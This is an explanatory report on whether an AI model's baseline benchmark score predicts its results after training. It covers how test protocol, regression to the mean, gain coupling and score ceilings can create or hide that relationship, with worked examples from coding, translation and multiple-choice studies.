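# Whether a Baseline Score Predicts a Model's Later Results, and How the Test Protocol Confounds the Prediction

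## What a baseline score is and what it is asked to predict

A baseline score is the first result an AI model gets on a test, before the training, new prompt or release whose effect someone wants to predict. Developers use baseline scores to decide which model to train further, and safety researchers use them to guess how a model will behave later. These predictions are sometimes right, but sometimes they only seem right because the way the test was run affected both the early and later scores.

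Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, had to make a forecast of this sort when it built its model Composer 2. It needed an existing model to start from and had three openly available candidates. Turning even one of them into a good coding agent takes a long and expensive round of training, so Cursor ran three cheap tests first. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives the results:

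| Candidate | Coding questions answered correctly (higher is better) | Error in reconstructing a file after many edits (lower is better) | Improbability assigned to Cursor's own code (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 68.9% | 66 | 11.75M |
| Kimi K2.5 | 83.2% | 86 | 13.81M |
| GLM-5 | 79.2% | 92 | 14.11M |

DeepSeek comes first on two of these tests and last on the other. Cursor chose Kimi K2.5, citing its generally strong results and its efficiency on the company's infrastructure. Cursor deliberately left out coding-agent benchmarks, which it finds less predictive of final performance because reinforcement learning can drastically change a model's agentic skills. None of this shows whether Kimi was the right pick, because a company that trains only the model it chose doesn't learn how the others would have performed after training.

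### The terms

*Position* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2025) uses "base model" for a model that has only been pre-trained, meaning it has learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of writing. Post-training is any later training that turns the model into an assistant or an agent. The developer may give the model worked examples to imitate (supervised fine-tuning) or reward its outputs (reinforcement learning). When a program checks each answer and rewards the correct ones, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

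A probe is any test that researchers give a model to measure a capability or a safety-relevant behaviour. Interpretability researchers also use the word for a classifier that works on a model's internal activations, which this report always calls an "activation probe". The outcome is the later result that the baseline score is meant to predict, and the gain is the outcome minus the baseline score. The protocol is everything about running and scoring the test other than the model and the questions.

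### From a question to a score

HumanEval is a set of 164 hand-written Python problems, one of which asks for a function that adds up the odd numbers in the even positions of a list. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) prompt the model with a header with the function's name and arguments, and a short description with three examples. Their choice of prompt is an easily overlooked part of the protocol, and a prompt without the examples would make a different test.

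The model then writes one token at a time, drawing each at random from a probability distribution. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks something other than the most likely token. Another setting, nucleus sampling at 0.95, restricts the draw to the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. The model would keep writing more functions if nothing stopped it, so Chen and colleagues end the sample when a new line begins with "def", "class" or one of a few other strings. They then run the sample against unit tests in an isolated environment. An attempt scores 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise. OpenAI's 12-billion-parameter Codex model scores 1 on this problem in about 17% of attempts. It succeeds 90% of the time on an easier problem, adding one to each element of a list, and 0.5% of the time on one about decoding a scrambled string.

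Code is easy to score because tests can run the answer directly. With a multiple-choice question, a program called an answer extractor usually has to find the chosen letter in the model's prose. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) describes one in full. It tries five text patterns in order (such as "the answer is" plus a letter), then has a small language model, GPT-4o mini, name the letter. It uses the pattern match only when GPT-4o mini gives no result. The choice of extraction rule can change a score greatly. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), one fixed set of generated answers scored from 54.59% to 90.37% under three different rules.

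A compact way to write all this down, adapted from *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), is

score = A(E(I(m, P(D)))).

D is the set of questions and m is the model. P turns questions into prompts, I runs the model under particular sampling settings, E extracts and marks the answers, and A combines the marks into one number. P, I, E and A make up the protocol. A protocol effect is a change in the score that results from changing any of these four while m and D stay fixed.

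A careful paper specifies each setting of its test protocol, but another careful paper can choose different settings. *Router Prior Bias* (2026), for example, specifies a temperature of 0.6, nucleus sampling at 0.95, a limit of 8,192 tokens, an average over five attempts, and a boxed final answer for mathematics. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a request for comments from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes consistent practices in this area as "only beginning to emerge".

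### Later score, later ranking, gain

People who say that a baseline "predicts" may mean that it forecasts the later score, or the later ranking of several models, or the gain. These come apart easily. Take three invented models:

| Model | Baseline score | Outcome | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 70 | 50 |
| B | 40 | 75 | 35 |
| C | 60 | 80 | 20 |

Ranking the models by baseline score gives the exact order of their later scores, but models with higher baselines gained less. This is partly built in, because the gain is the later score minus the baseline. Predicting each later score by adding the average gain of 35 to the baseline misses A and C by 15 points each.

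Suppose instead that models A, B and C start at 20, 60 and 62 and finish at 41, 81 and 79. Adding 20 points to each baseline then predicts every final score to within three points. But a laboratory that uses the baseline to choose the best final model will pick C, which finishes two points behind B.

Researchers have studied all three questions. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs*, treat the choice among base models as a ranking problem. They look for a score, computable before post-training, that puts the models in the order they will have afterwards. *PACE* (2026) treats predicting a model's score and predicting which of two models is stronger as separate goals with separate predictors. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, examine gains and find that a high score after supervised fine-tuning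 does not reliably predict how much reinforcement learning will add. For example, fine-tuning on short, easy examples raised the score quickly but left less improvement for later.

For rankings the usual statistic is Spearman's rank correlation, ρ. Replace each score by its rank, then compute the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two lists of ranks. Without ties this reduces to

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

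where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. A value of 1 means identical order and −1 means reversed order. In Cursor's table the coding questions rank Kimi, GLM, DeepSeek, while the other two tests both rank DeepSeek, Kimi, GLM. The rank differences are 1, 1 and 2, their squares add up to 6, and ρ = 1 − 36/24 = −0.5. With three models ρ can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, so nobody should read much into that figure.

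Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026) write in *Before They Can Solve* that ordering the candidates correctly is "all checkpoint selection needs" (a checkpoint is a saved version of a model). A perfect ordering is enough, but a baseline with a high rank correlation (ρ) can still put the wrong model first. Suppose a baseline ranks ten models correctly except that it moves the true fourth-best to the top. Then ρ is still 0.93, but a laboratory that chooses the top-ranked model trains the wrong one. After post-training, the best of the ten models in their study scores 80.6% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, and the fourth-best scores 71.3%, so the mistake would lower the final score by about nine points.

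### What is being compared

A forecast also needs a unit of comparison. Cursor compared whole models from different makers, which differ in size, data and training recipe. A baseline can rank such models well only because larger models tend to do better on most tasks.

Versions of a single model are a harder test, because they differ less than separate models do. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned the same starting model on different data or for different lengths of time before reinforcement learning. In one set of runs with Llama3-8B, the score before reinforcement learning explained 43% of the variation in the score after it (R² = 0.43). *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) takes successive checkpoints from one model's pre-training and finds that those with better results before reinforcement learning generally have better results after it. The two findings are compatible, because a model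 halfway through pre-training differs from the finished one far more than two fine-tuned versions of the finished one differ from each other, and large differences make later results easier to predict.

A baseline score can also be used to predict the result on a single question, such as whether a model that solves the odd-numbers problem 17% of the time will solve it after training. A baseline may predict the average over a whole test but fail to predict results on individual questions, since gains on some questions can cancel losses on others.

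### Counting several attempts

Reinforcement learning needs an occasional success to reward, and even a model with a success rate of 0.5% on a question can provide one. Researchers therefore often report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, then pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k. For the string-decoding problem, where p = 0.005, pass@100 is about 39%. Yu (2025), in *Pass@k Metric for RLVR*, interprets a low pass@1 with a high pass@k as a sign that the model can produce correct solutions but gives them little probability.

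Nobody knows p exactly, so it has to be estimated. Chen and colleagues sample n answers to a question, with n at least as large as k, count the c correct ones and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. The fraction is the share of all possible batches of k answers that contain no correct one. With n = 10 samples, c = 2 correct and k = 5, there are C(10, 5) = 252 batches, and C(8, 5) = 56 of them consist entirely of wrong answers. So pass@5 = 1 − 56/252 = 7/9, or about 78%. The tempting shortcut is to put the observed rate c/n = 0.2 in place of p, which gives 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased, and on average it comes out too low. The score for the whole test is the average of the estimates over its questions.

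The protocol sets k, the number of attempts per question, and this choice can decide which model looks better. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) gives an invented example with three questions. One set of success rates is 0.001, 0.7 and 0.9, and the other is 0.05, 0.1 and 0.25. The first set leads by 53% to 13% at one attempt but trails by 67% to 84% at 20, because it still has almost no chance on one question while the other set has some chance on all three. The paper puts the crossing at roughly k = 20, but by the formula it comes at 11. A laboratory choosing between two models with these success rates would choose differently depending on k.

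### Intrinsic difficulty

When a baseline score successfully predicts later results, the most natural explanation is that it reflects intrinsic difficulty, meaning how hard the questions are for the model when the protocol doesn't hinder it. A low score would then mean that the model lacks some ability the questions require, and a better prompt or extractor would barely change the score.

A single score cannot separate a model's ability from the answer extractor's accuracy. A model that scores 20% might be able to answer a fifth of the questions, with the extractor reading every answer correctly, or it might be able to answer four fifths, with the extractor recognising only one correct answer in four. These two cases suggest very different later results for the model.

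Real scores have the same ambiguity. Yu and colleagues ran six base models on SWE-bench Verified from start to finish, with the software tools an agent would use. Five scored 0.0%, but their published post-trained versions scored between 38.8% and 80.6%. Yu and colleagues attribute the zeros to the base models' inability to operate the tools, and suspect that the sixth model, which scored 20.2%, was more familiar with the format. That is plausible, but post-training changed more than the models' handling of tools, so the later scores do not prove that the base models already had the ability. *Inference for Reasoning Models* provides a clearer example because the model stayed the same. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge with four options per question, the model scored between 75.20% and 77.20% in three compatible set-ups. It scored 21.10%, below the 25% expected from guessing, in a fourth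 set-up whose scoring method looked for the answer letter in a position where the prompt format did not reliably put it.

Chan and colleagues' more basic objection is that a base model continues text, and plausible text includes wrong answers. A textbook may print a mistaken solution and then explain the mistake, so a base model that follows "Answer:" with a wrong letter may be producing a plausible continuation rather than failing to find the right answer. One can reply that good training text mostly contains correct answers, which makes the model more likely to give them. Chan and colleagues answer that good teaching material also demonstrates errors. Their objection is a reason not to treat a base model's score as a measure of its reasoning, but it doesn't rule out using the score to predict later results, since a score can be a good predictor even if it doesn't measure reasoning.

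Intrinsic difficulty therefore has to be inferred from many results. In its report AI 800-3, NIST fits a statistical model to the answers of 22 language models on three benchmarks and uses it to estimate the difficulty of individual questions. Such estimates are much better than a single score, but they still depend on the test protocol. If the same extractor processes all 22 models' answers and misreads the correct answer to a question, that question will look hard for every model.

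## How a baseline can look predictive when it is not

Later scores can rise with baseline scores because strong models stay strong. But scores also depend on the test protocol and on luck, and either can create or hide this pattern independently of the models' abilities. Simple algebra shows how much each factor contributes.

### Ability, protocol and noise

Write a model's baseline score X and its outcome Y as

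X = A + P + e

Y = B + Q + u.

A is the average score the model would get before training if the protocol didn't hinder it, and B is the same average after training. P and Q are the protocol effects in the baseline and later tests, so if a prompt lowers a model's baseline score by 20 points, P = −20. The noise terms e and u cover whatever varies between runs of the same test, such as the random choice of tokens.

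Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together across a set of models. For each model, take each quantity's distance from its average and multiply the two distances, then average these products over the models. The covariance of a quantity with itself is its variance. If the noise is independent of everything else, then

cov(X, Y) = cov(A, B) + cov(P, Q) + cov(A, Q) + cov(P, B).

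A forecaster hopes that all of this covariance comes from cov(A, B), which is positive when able models stay able. But cov(P, Q) is also positive when models with a poor protocol at baseline also have a poor one later. If each model's protocol lowers its score by the same amount both times, Q equals P and the term becomes var(P), which is never negative. The two mixed terms are zero if the choice of protocol is unrelated to ability. In practice it may be related, because a developer with a strong model may also have put more work into its prompts, and then the mixed terms make the baseline look even more predictive.

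For gains the algebra is

cov(X, Y − X) = cov(X, Y) − var(X).

Dividing this by var(X) shows that the slope of gain on baseline equals the slope of outcome on baseline, minus 1. So models with higher baselines gain less, on average, unless each extra point of baseline goes with at least one extra point of outcome.

### Six equal models

Suppose six models would all score 50% under a good protocol, and training truly improves each of them by 10 points. Three of them are first tested under a weak protocol that lowers their scores by 20 points.

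| | Baseline | Outcome if each keeps its protocol | Gain | Outcome if all use the strong protocol | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three models that start on the weak protocol | 30 | 40 | 10 | 60 | 30 |
| Three models that start on the strong protocol | 50 | 60 | 10 | 60 | 10 |

If each model keeps its own protocol, the baseline correlates perfectly with the outcome. Someone who saw only the scores could report that strong models stay strong, though all six are equally able throughout. Because ability doesn't vary between models, cov(A, B) is zero, and the whole covariance of 100 comes from cov(P, Q). This could easily happen when several developers publish results and each keeps using its own prompt.

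If an evaluator instead retests all six under the strong protocol, all six outcomes are the same and the gains are 30 and 10. cov(X, Y) is zero, so the slope of gain on baseline is −1, and a low baseline seems to predict a large gain. The evaluator might report that training helps weak models most, when it helped all six equally.

The test protocol can produce much of a correlation even when models also differ in ability. Suppose that ability before training is uncorrelated with ability afterwards, and that each has a standard deviation of 10 points across models. If half the models are tested with the weak protocol both times, and it lowers their scores by 20 points, the protocol effect also has a standard deviation of 10 points. The baseline then correlates with the outcome at 0.5, entirely because of the protocol.

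Training can also change how much a protocol affects a model's score, even when the protocol stays the same. In *Outside the Purview of the Reward* (2026), a model's score on MATH, a mathematics test, rose by 34.80 points. Nearly all of that rise was associated with an increase in the share of answers in the expected boxed format, from 55.2% to 91.6%. This doesn't prove that the earlier unboxed answers were correct.

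### Regression to the mean

Luck alone can make low scorers improve. Lane, in *Regression Toward the Mean*, describes a test with six coin flips to predict and six history questions. Someone who gets 10 out of 12 probably knows some history and also guessed well on the coins. On a second, similar test, the knowledge will still help but the luck won't carry over, so the best forecast lies between the first score and the average. For the same reason, people who did badly the first time will, on average, do better.

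The size of the effect follows from the algebra above. Suppose that an evaluator tests a group of models twice and changes nothing in between. Ability is the same both times (B = A), there are no protocol effects, and the two noise terms are independent and equally large. The covariance of the two scores is then var(A), while the variance of the baseline is var(A) + var(e). Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that would recur in a repeat of the test, which here is var(A) / (var(A) + var(e)). That is also the slope of outcome on baseline. The slope of gain on baseline is therefore

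−(1 − reliability).

If a test has 30 questions, drawn afresh each time, and the models get about half right, the standard error of a score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 30), or about 9 points. If the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the reliability is 100 / (100 + 83), or about 0.55, and the slope of gain on baseline is about −0.45. A model that scores 20 points below average will, on average, score 9 points higher on the retest without having improved. The correlation between baseline and gain is about −0.48, which could easily be mistaken for a real effect. With 300 questions, the slope shrinks to about −0.08. Reusing the same questions also reduces the noise, because a question that a model always answers the same way adds none.

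Regression to the mean is strongest when models are chosen by their scores. Lane describes an experiment in which researchers gave the drug propranolol to 25 high-school students with suspected test anxiety, chosen because they had done worse on the SAT, an American college admissions test, than their other results suggested. On a retest they improved by 120 points on average, against the 38 points expected from taking the test again. But the selection favoured students who had been unlucky the first time, and they would probably have improved by more than 38 points without the drug. Lane's solution is to assign students randomly to the drug or a control group, so that both groups regress equally.

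The control is much easier to run for AI models, since an evaluator can retest the untrained model and nothing from the first test remains in its weights. It is also worth running for high scorers. The ten baseball players with the highest batting averages in 1998 hit an average of 33 points (0.033) lower in 1999, and a laboratory that picks the best of ten checkpoints on a short test should likewise expect that checkpoint to score lower on a retest.

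Another remedy is to measure the baseline twice. Call the two results X₁ and X₂. The evaluator uses X₁ to order the models from low to high but calculates the gain as Y − X₂. Bad luck in X₁ then no longer inflates the gain, and, with protocol effects still set aside,

cov(X₁, Y − X₂) = cov(A, B − A).

This covariance is zero when nothing has changed, as it should be. Dividing it by the covariance of the two baselines, which is var(A), gives the slope of true gain on true ability. A single 60-question test can provide both baselines. Thirty questions are used to rank the models, and the other thirty, asked before and after training, are used to measure the gain.

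This method requires the two measurements to be independent, and it removes only noise. If both baselines use the same weak protocol, both include its effect. In the six-model example, a second weak test would give 30 again, and the gains would still be 30 and 10. Measuring X₂ under the strong protocol would give 50 for every model and a gain of 10 for each, but this works only because we know which protocol is the good one in the example. Noise in the outcome also remains, and it limits the correlation that even a perfect predictor could reach (the noise ceiling).

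### Slopes near −1

A low baseline can go with a large gain even when the scores contain no noise. *When correcting for regression to the mean is worse than no correction* (2025) distinguishes two causes of this pattern. Regression to the mean comes from measurement error. "Mathematical coupling" arises because the gain is calculated by subtracting the baseline from the later score. If the later score is unrelated to the baseline, the slope of outcome on baseline is 0 and the slope of gain on baseline is −1.

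*Beyond Recall* (Gulaya, 2026) found a slope of almost exactly this size. The study tested whether a written profile of a person helps a language model predict that person's behaviour. Gulaya also developed the tool that writes the profiles. The study covered 14 writers of old autobiographies, so each baseline score is for a person, and the model making the predictions is always Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku had to predict how each writer would act or respond in situations from one half of the book, and five language models judged the predictions on a scale from 1 to 5. At baseline, Haiku got only the writer's name and the question. It then got facts extracted from the other half of the book and a profile of about 5,000 words.

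Baseline scores hardly predicted later scores in Gulaya's results. The slope of the later score on the baseline was only 0.04, with baselines ranging from 1.02 to 2.77 and later scores averaging 2.44. The authors with the lowest baselines therefore gained most, and the slope of gain on baseline was −0.96. Gulaya's main conclusion is that the profile helps most when the model has the least prior information about the person. However, Haiku's score for Sunity Devee, an Indian author, rose from 1.03 to 2.41, while its score for Olaudah Equiano, an eighteenth-century writer, fell from 2.77 to 2.42. The later scores were nearly equal, so the difference in gain came almost entirely from the difference in baselines.

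Gulaya ran two shuffling tests on this slope, with opposite results. The first shuffles the gains among the authors, and none of its 10,000 shuffles produced a slope as steep as the real one, −0.96. But a shuffled gain is no longer the difference between an author's two scores, so this test removes the arithmetic that produces the slope. The second test shuffles the later scores and recalculates each gain. Its slopes average −0.998, and the real slope is typical of them (p = 0.77). The second test is the right one, and Gulaya accepts in an appendix that the slope is not independent evidence of a stronger effect on people with low baselines.

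The practical advice may still hold. If everyone ends up near 2.4 with a profile, a profile adds most for people who would otherwise get 1, but the data don't show that profiles work better on such people. The test protocol may also have lowered the baselines, because the judges were supposed to give a refusal the lowest mark. About 41% of the baseline answers got a 1, and in about 93% of those Haiku declined to make a prediction. A prompt that told it to guess anyway might have raised the baselines and shrunk the gains.

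The study does check one difference in protocol. The questions for Philip Gilbert Hamerton, a British author, came from an older version of the procedure, and he had the largest gain, from 1.26 to 2.77. Gulaya calls his baseline the lowest, though two others in the study's table are lower, and worried that he alone might account for the slope. Without him the slope is −0.89, which Gulaya takes as a sign that the result holds up. This shows that one author with unusual questions didn't create the pattern, but leaving him out doesn't remove the coupling, because a slope of −0.89 still means that an extra point of baseline goes with only 0.11 extra points later. Hamerton also accounts for 15 of the 60 largest jumps on single questions, and Gulaya says the design cannot separate the effect of the older questions from that of the model's limited knowledge of him.

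*GRADE* (2026), a paper on representing AI agent runs as graphs, handles the same problem well. Across six datasets, it found a correlation of −0.658 between baseline and gain. It then held the baselines fixed and recalculated the correlation for all 720 ways of assigning the later scores to them. More than half of these assignments gave a correlation at least as strong (p = 0.56), so the paper concludes that its six points cannot distinguish a real relationship from the arithmetic of calculating gain from the baseline.

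None of this makes every slope near −1 an illusion. Jeong, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *ConlangBench*, trained a model called Qwen3.5-9B to translate between English and eight constructed languages. They scored translations by their overlap with a reference, on a scale up to 100. For translation from English, three of the eight results were:

| Language | Before training | After training | Gain |
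|---|---|---|---|
| Klingon | 7.9 | 56.5 | 48.6 |
| Quenya | 8.6 | 68.3 | 59.7 |
| Esperanto | 49.5 | 54.3 | 4.8 |

Across all eight languages, the gain correlates with the baseline at −0.89, while the later score correlates with it at only 0.27. Luck can't explain much of this, since each language had 1,000 test pairs. Klingon and Quenya started low because their vocabularies are invented, while Esperanto borrows its words from natural languages that the model already knows. Training closed most of that gap, so a low baseline really did go with a large gain here. Interlingua had the highest score both before and after training, but the baselines predicted the rest of the final order poorly. Quenya rose from seventh to second, and Esperanto fell from second to sixth.

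### Ceilings

A model that already scores 95% can't gain more than 5 points, so high baselines go with small gains for this reason as well. Hou, Mudunuri and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models*, use a decomposition that makes the effect exact. Let x be the baseline accuracy as a fraction. The repair rate R is the share of wrong answers that become right, and the harm rate H is the share of right answers that become wrong. Then

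gain = (1 − x)R − xH.

In their method, a small model writes a hint about a picture, and a larger model receives the hint along with the question. One example photograph shows three people in a fire department vehicle. Without the hint, the larger model wrongly calls them firefighters. The hint is to check whether they wear uniforms or casual summer clothes, and with it the larger model correctly answers that they are visitors.

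Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite initially scored 82.88% on a test of 1,145 such questions. With the hints, it corrected 121 of its 196 wrong answers (61.73%) but got 33 of the 949 questions it had answered correctly wrong (3.48%). This was a net gain of 88 correct answers, or 7.7 percentage points.

Now suppose that a method repairs half of any model's wrong answers and breaks 5% of its right ones. A model with a baseline score of 60% gains 17 percentage points, and one at 90% gains half a point. Above about 91%, the method breaks more answers than it repairs. The gains differ only because the models start with different proportions of right and wrong answers.

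A common correction is normalised gain, which divides the gain by the room left above the baseline:

gain / (1 − x) = R − Hx / (1 − x).

If a method never breaks a right answer, the normalised gain equals the repair rate, and the ceiling no longer affects it. Otherwise, it only partly corrects for the ceiling. In the invented example, the normalised gain is 0.43 for the model at 60% but only 0.05 for the one at 90%, though both have the same repair and harm rates. Normalised gain also magnifies luck at high baseline scores, because one percentage point gained by luck is a fifth of the remaining room for a model at 95%.

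Hou and colleagues compared gains from hints with baseline scores across 17 model-test pairs. The correlation was −0.60, and gains were about 1.9 points smaller for each additional 10 points of baseline. The four pairs with baselines of at least 85% gained 0.98 points on average, compared with 6.17 for the other 13. After they divided each gain by the room left for improvement, the correlation fell to −0.19 and was no longer statistically significant. They conclude that hints helped strong models less because those models had fewer errors left to correct, and that strong models were no worse at correcting the errors they still made.

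This is probably right. The repair rate is the more direct evidence, and it did not fall at higher baselines. If anything, it rose (r = 0.41, p = 0.10). But 17 points are too few to rule out a real decline in normalised gain. Even if all 17 were independent, a correlation of −0.19 would be compatible with true values from about −0.6 to 0.3. They aren't fully independent, since three of the models appear on four tests each. Rerunning a model without a hint can also repair some answers and break others, so both rates may include noise.

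### Baselines for single questions

The same problems arise when someone uses a model's baseline score on a single question to predict whether a new version of the model will do better on that question. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) studied this with 2,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with ten options per question. It compared Llama 3 with Llama 3.1, which scored 37.0% and 38.6% overall, and Qwen 2.5 with Qwen 3, which scored 44.9% and 47.7%. Each model answered each question ten times.

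Cacioli adapted the Reliable Change Index, which clinical psychologists use to decide whether a patient has really changed. The index divides the change in a score by the standard error expected from noise, and a result beyond ±1.96 counts as reliable. To estimate the noise, Cacioli repeatedly split the model's ten answers to each question into two random halves, compared the halves, and corrected for their small size. The resulting reliabilities were between 0.966 and 0.996, so a question counts as changed if the number of correct answers rises or falls by at least two.

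The overall gains were small, but many individual questions had larger changes in both directions. Llama 3.1 got reliably better on 11.0% of the questions and reliably worse on 10.3%. The figures for Qwen 3 were 15.3% and 12.7%. Questions with low baselines mostly improved, while those with high baselines mostly got worse. Among the Llama questions with baselines of at most 20%, 163 improved and none got worse. Among those with baselines of at least 80%, 105 got worse and none improved.

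Cacioli attributes this direction to regression towards the middle, and some of it is unavoidable because a question that a model never gets right can't get worse. Cacioli's breakdown adds to the effect by leaving out questions that both versions always get wrong or both always get right, which make up 52.4% of the Llama set and 67.4% of the Qwen set. A question with a baseline of zero therefore stays in only if the new version gets it right at least once, so every such question in the breakdown went up.

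Some shifts that count as reliable here could be due to chance. For a question that a model gets right half the time, ten answers give a standard error of about 16 points, and the difference between two such results has a standard error of about 22. A 20-point shift on that question counts as reliable but is well within chance. The single noise estimate is so low because a model gets most questions nearly always right or nearly always wrong. However, Cacioli reports that even more changes counted as reliable when noise was estimated separately by difficulty, and many shifts are too large to be noise on any estimate. The median shift among changed questions was 50 points for Llama and 90 for Qwen.

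Regression is less able to explain which subjects improved. Llama 3.1 got worse in physics but improved in law, economics and psychology, while Qwen 3 got worse in law but improved in the other three. Cacioli argues that regression doesn't depend on subject, so if it explained everything, the same subjects would rise and fall in both families. This argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because if a family starts with many high-baseline physics questions, scores on more of them will fall. Comparing physics and law questions with equal baselines would be a stronger test.

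The evidence is also less consistent for Llama than for Qwen. Cacioli compares 321 improvements and 270 deteriorations with a threshold of 229, obtained by shuffling the version labels, to show that the Llama changes exceed chance. But the percentages for the whole test imply only about 220 and 206, and the questions left out can't explain the difference because they didn't change. The lower counts fit the breakdown by difficulty, and neither exceeds the threshold. For Qwen, the improvements narrowly exceed their threshold (306 against 299), but the deteriorations don't (254).

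A baseline taken from a single answer is even less reliable. Cacioli compared one answer per question from each Llama version and found apparent changes on 329 questions, but 83 of these showed no reliable change over ten answers. The single-answer comparison also missed 179 of the 425 questions on which results had reliably changed.

### Equal and unequal protocol effects

A poor protocol doesn't always make a baseline less predictive. If it lowers every model's baseline by the same 20 points, P is a constant and its covariance with anything is zero, so the ranking of the models and the correlation between baseline and outcome stay the same. A later switch to a better protocol would then add 20 points to every gain without changing which model gained most.

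Protocol effects are rarely that even, if only because a model that scores 10% can't lose 20 points. Consider an answer extractor that misses a quarter of each model's correct answers. A model with a true accuracy of 40% scores 30%, and one with a true accuracy of 80% scores 60%. The ranking stays the same, but if the evaluator later fixes the extractor, the weaker model gains 10 points and the stronger one gains 20, though neither model has changed. A high baseline then seems to predict a large gain, the reverse of what happened with the six equal models.

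Two models swap places in a ranking if the protocol favours the weaker one by more than the gap in ability between them, so closely matched models are the most likely to swap. Hou and colleagues' results may include an example. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-5 Nano scored 84.37% on the picture questions and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored 82.88%. With an instruction to think step by step, GPT-5 Nano fell to 82.79% and Gemini rose to 84.10%. The two models corrected similar shares of their wrong answers (18% and 21%), but GPT-5 Nano changed 5.3% of its right answers to wrong ones, compared with 2.9% for Gemini. Each score has a standard error of about one point, so the gaps are small, and repeated runs with both prompts would be needed to tell whether the instruction really favours Gemini.

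## Whether scores before training predict results after it

In several large studies, scores before training predict results after it. How well they predict depends on how much the models differ and which score is used as the baseline. The ranking of models from different makers is the easiest to predict, and the gain on a single question is the hardest.

### Ten base models and their coding agents

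Most base models score zero as coding agents, so an agent benchmark can't rank them. To get around this, Yu and colleagues at NVIDIA record a stronger model (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 or Kimi K3) solving a coding task, then give the base model the record up to just before the edit that solved it.

To find that edit, they replay the recorded steps in a fresh copy of the code and run the task's tests. The first step after which the tests pass is the decisive step,

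T* = min{T ∈ C : V(P≤T) = 1},

where C is the set of steps that change code, P≤T is all the edits up to step T combined, and V is 1 if the tests pass and 0 otherwise. Running the tests is slow, so Yu and colleagues search by halving. If the tests pass after the middle edit, they continue in the first half of the record, and otherwise in the second half. This works as long as code that passes the tests keeps passing them. If the recorded agent solved the task, broke its solution and repaired it, the search may find the repair instead.

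They built three probes at the decisive step. Decisive-Action BPB (bits per byte) measures how much probability the base model gives to the recorded edit:

BPB = −(1/B) Σ log₂ p(t).

The sum runs over the tokens t of the edit, p(t) is the probability of each token given everything before it, and B is the edit's length in bytes. A lower BPB is better. At 0.1 bits per byte, a 500-byte edit has a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, so the model would almost never write exactly that edit, but a model with a lower BPB would be more likely to. Yu and colleagues exclude the tool call's labels and punctuation from the sum because these mostly test familiarity with the format.

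Patch MCQ is a multiple-choice question whose options are the edit that solved the task and three edits, written by other models, that failed the tests. The base model can reason for up to 1,000 tokens, and its answer is the letter with the highest probability. Models often favour a particular letter, so Yu and colleagues ask each question four times with the options rotated and average the probabilities for each option.

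Prefix-conditioned pass@K has the base model write the edit itself. It gets up to three steps per attempt.

For the main comparison, Yu and colleagues built the probes from a benchmark called DeepSWE, gave them to ten base models, and correlated the results with the post-trained versions' scores on SWE-bench Verified. They did the same with ordinary coding tests:

| Test given to the base models | ρ with SWE-bench Verified after post-training | Approximate 95% interval |
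|---|---|---|
| Decisive-Action BPB | 0.964 | 0.80 to 0.99 |
| Prefix-conditioned pass@32 | 0.951 | 0.74 to 0.99 |
| Patch MCQ | 0.867 | 0.42 to 0.98 |
| RepoBench (completing code that depends on other files) | 0.830 | 0.32 to 0.97 |
| CRUXEval-O (predicting a program's output) | 0.758 | 0.15 to 0.95 |
| LiveCodeBench (competition programming) | 0.455 | −0.28 to 0.85 |
| MBPP (short Python problems) | 0.091 | −0.57 to 0.68 |
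| HumanEval (short Python problems) | −0.394 | −0.83 to 0.34 |

Yu and colleagues give no confidence intervals. The 95% intervals here use a standard approximation, which converts ρ to z = ½ ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)), adds and subtracts 1.96 times the standard error, √((1 + ρ²/2)/(n − 3)), and converts the two ends back to correlations. The intervals are wide because there are only ten models, and they should probably be wider still because those models come from only seven makers, with three from NVIDIA itself and two from DeepSeek.

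Patch MCQ's lead over RepoBench is tiny. In the formula for ρ, the squared rank differences add up to 22 for Patch MCQ and 28 for RepoBench. That is a difference of 6, and swapping two models that are two places apart in a perfect order adds 8. HumanEval's ρ is negative, but its interval includes zero, so it doesn't show that models good at short Python problems make worse agents. Yu and colleagues point out that scores on such tests are bunched together. On MBPP the ten base models score between 67.2% and 86.0%, while their post-trained versions range from 38.8% to 80.6% on SWE-bench Verified.

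The decisive step may matter less than the design suggests. BPB averaged over every step of the record already gives a correlation of 0.915, and restricting it to the decisive step mainly corrects the order of two pairs of models. The choice of outcome matters more. When Yu and colleagues predict scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, the correlation for BPB drops to 0.833, partly because Kimi K2 ranks fourth of the ten models on SWE-bench Verified but eighth on Terminal-Bench.

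### What the correlations could reflect

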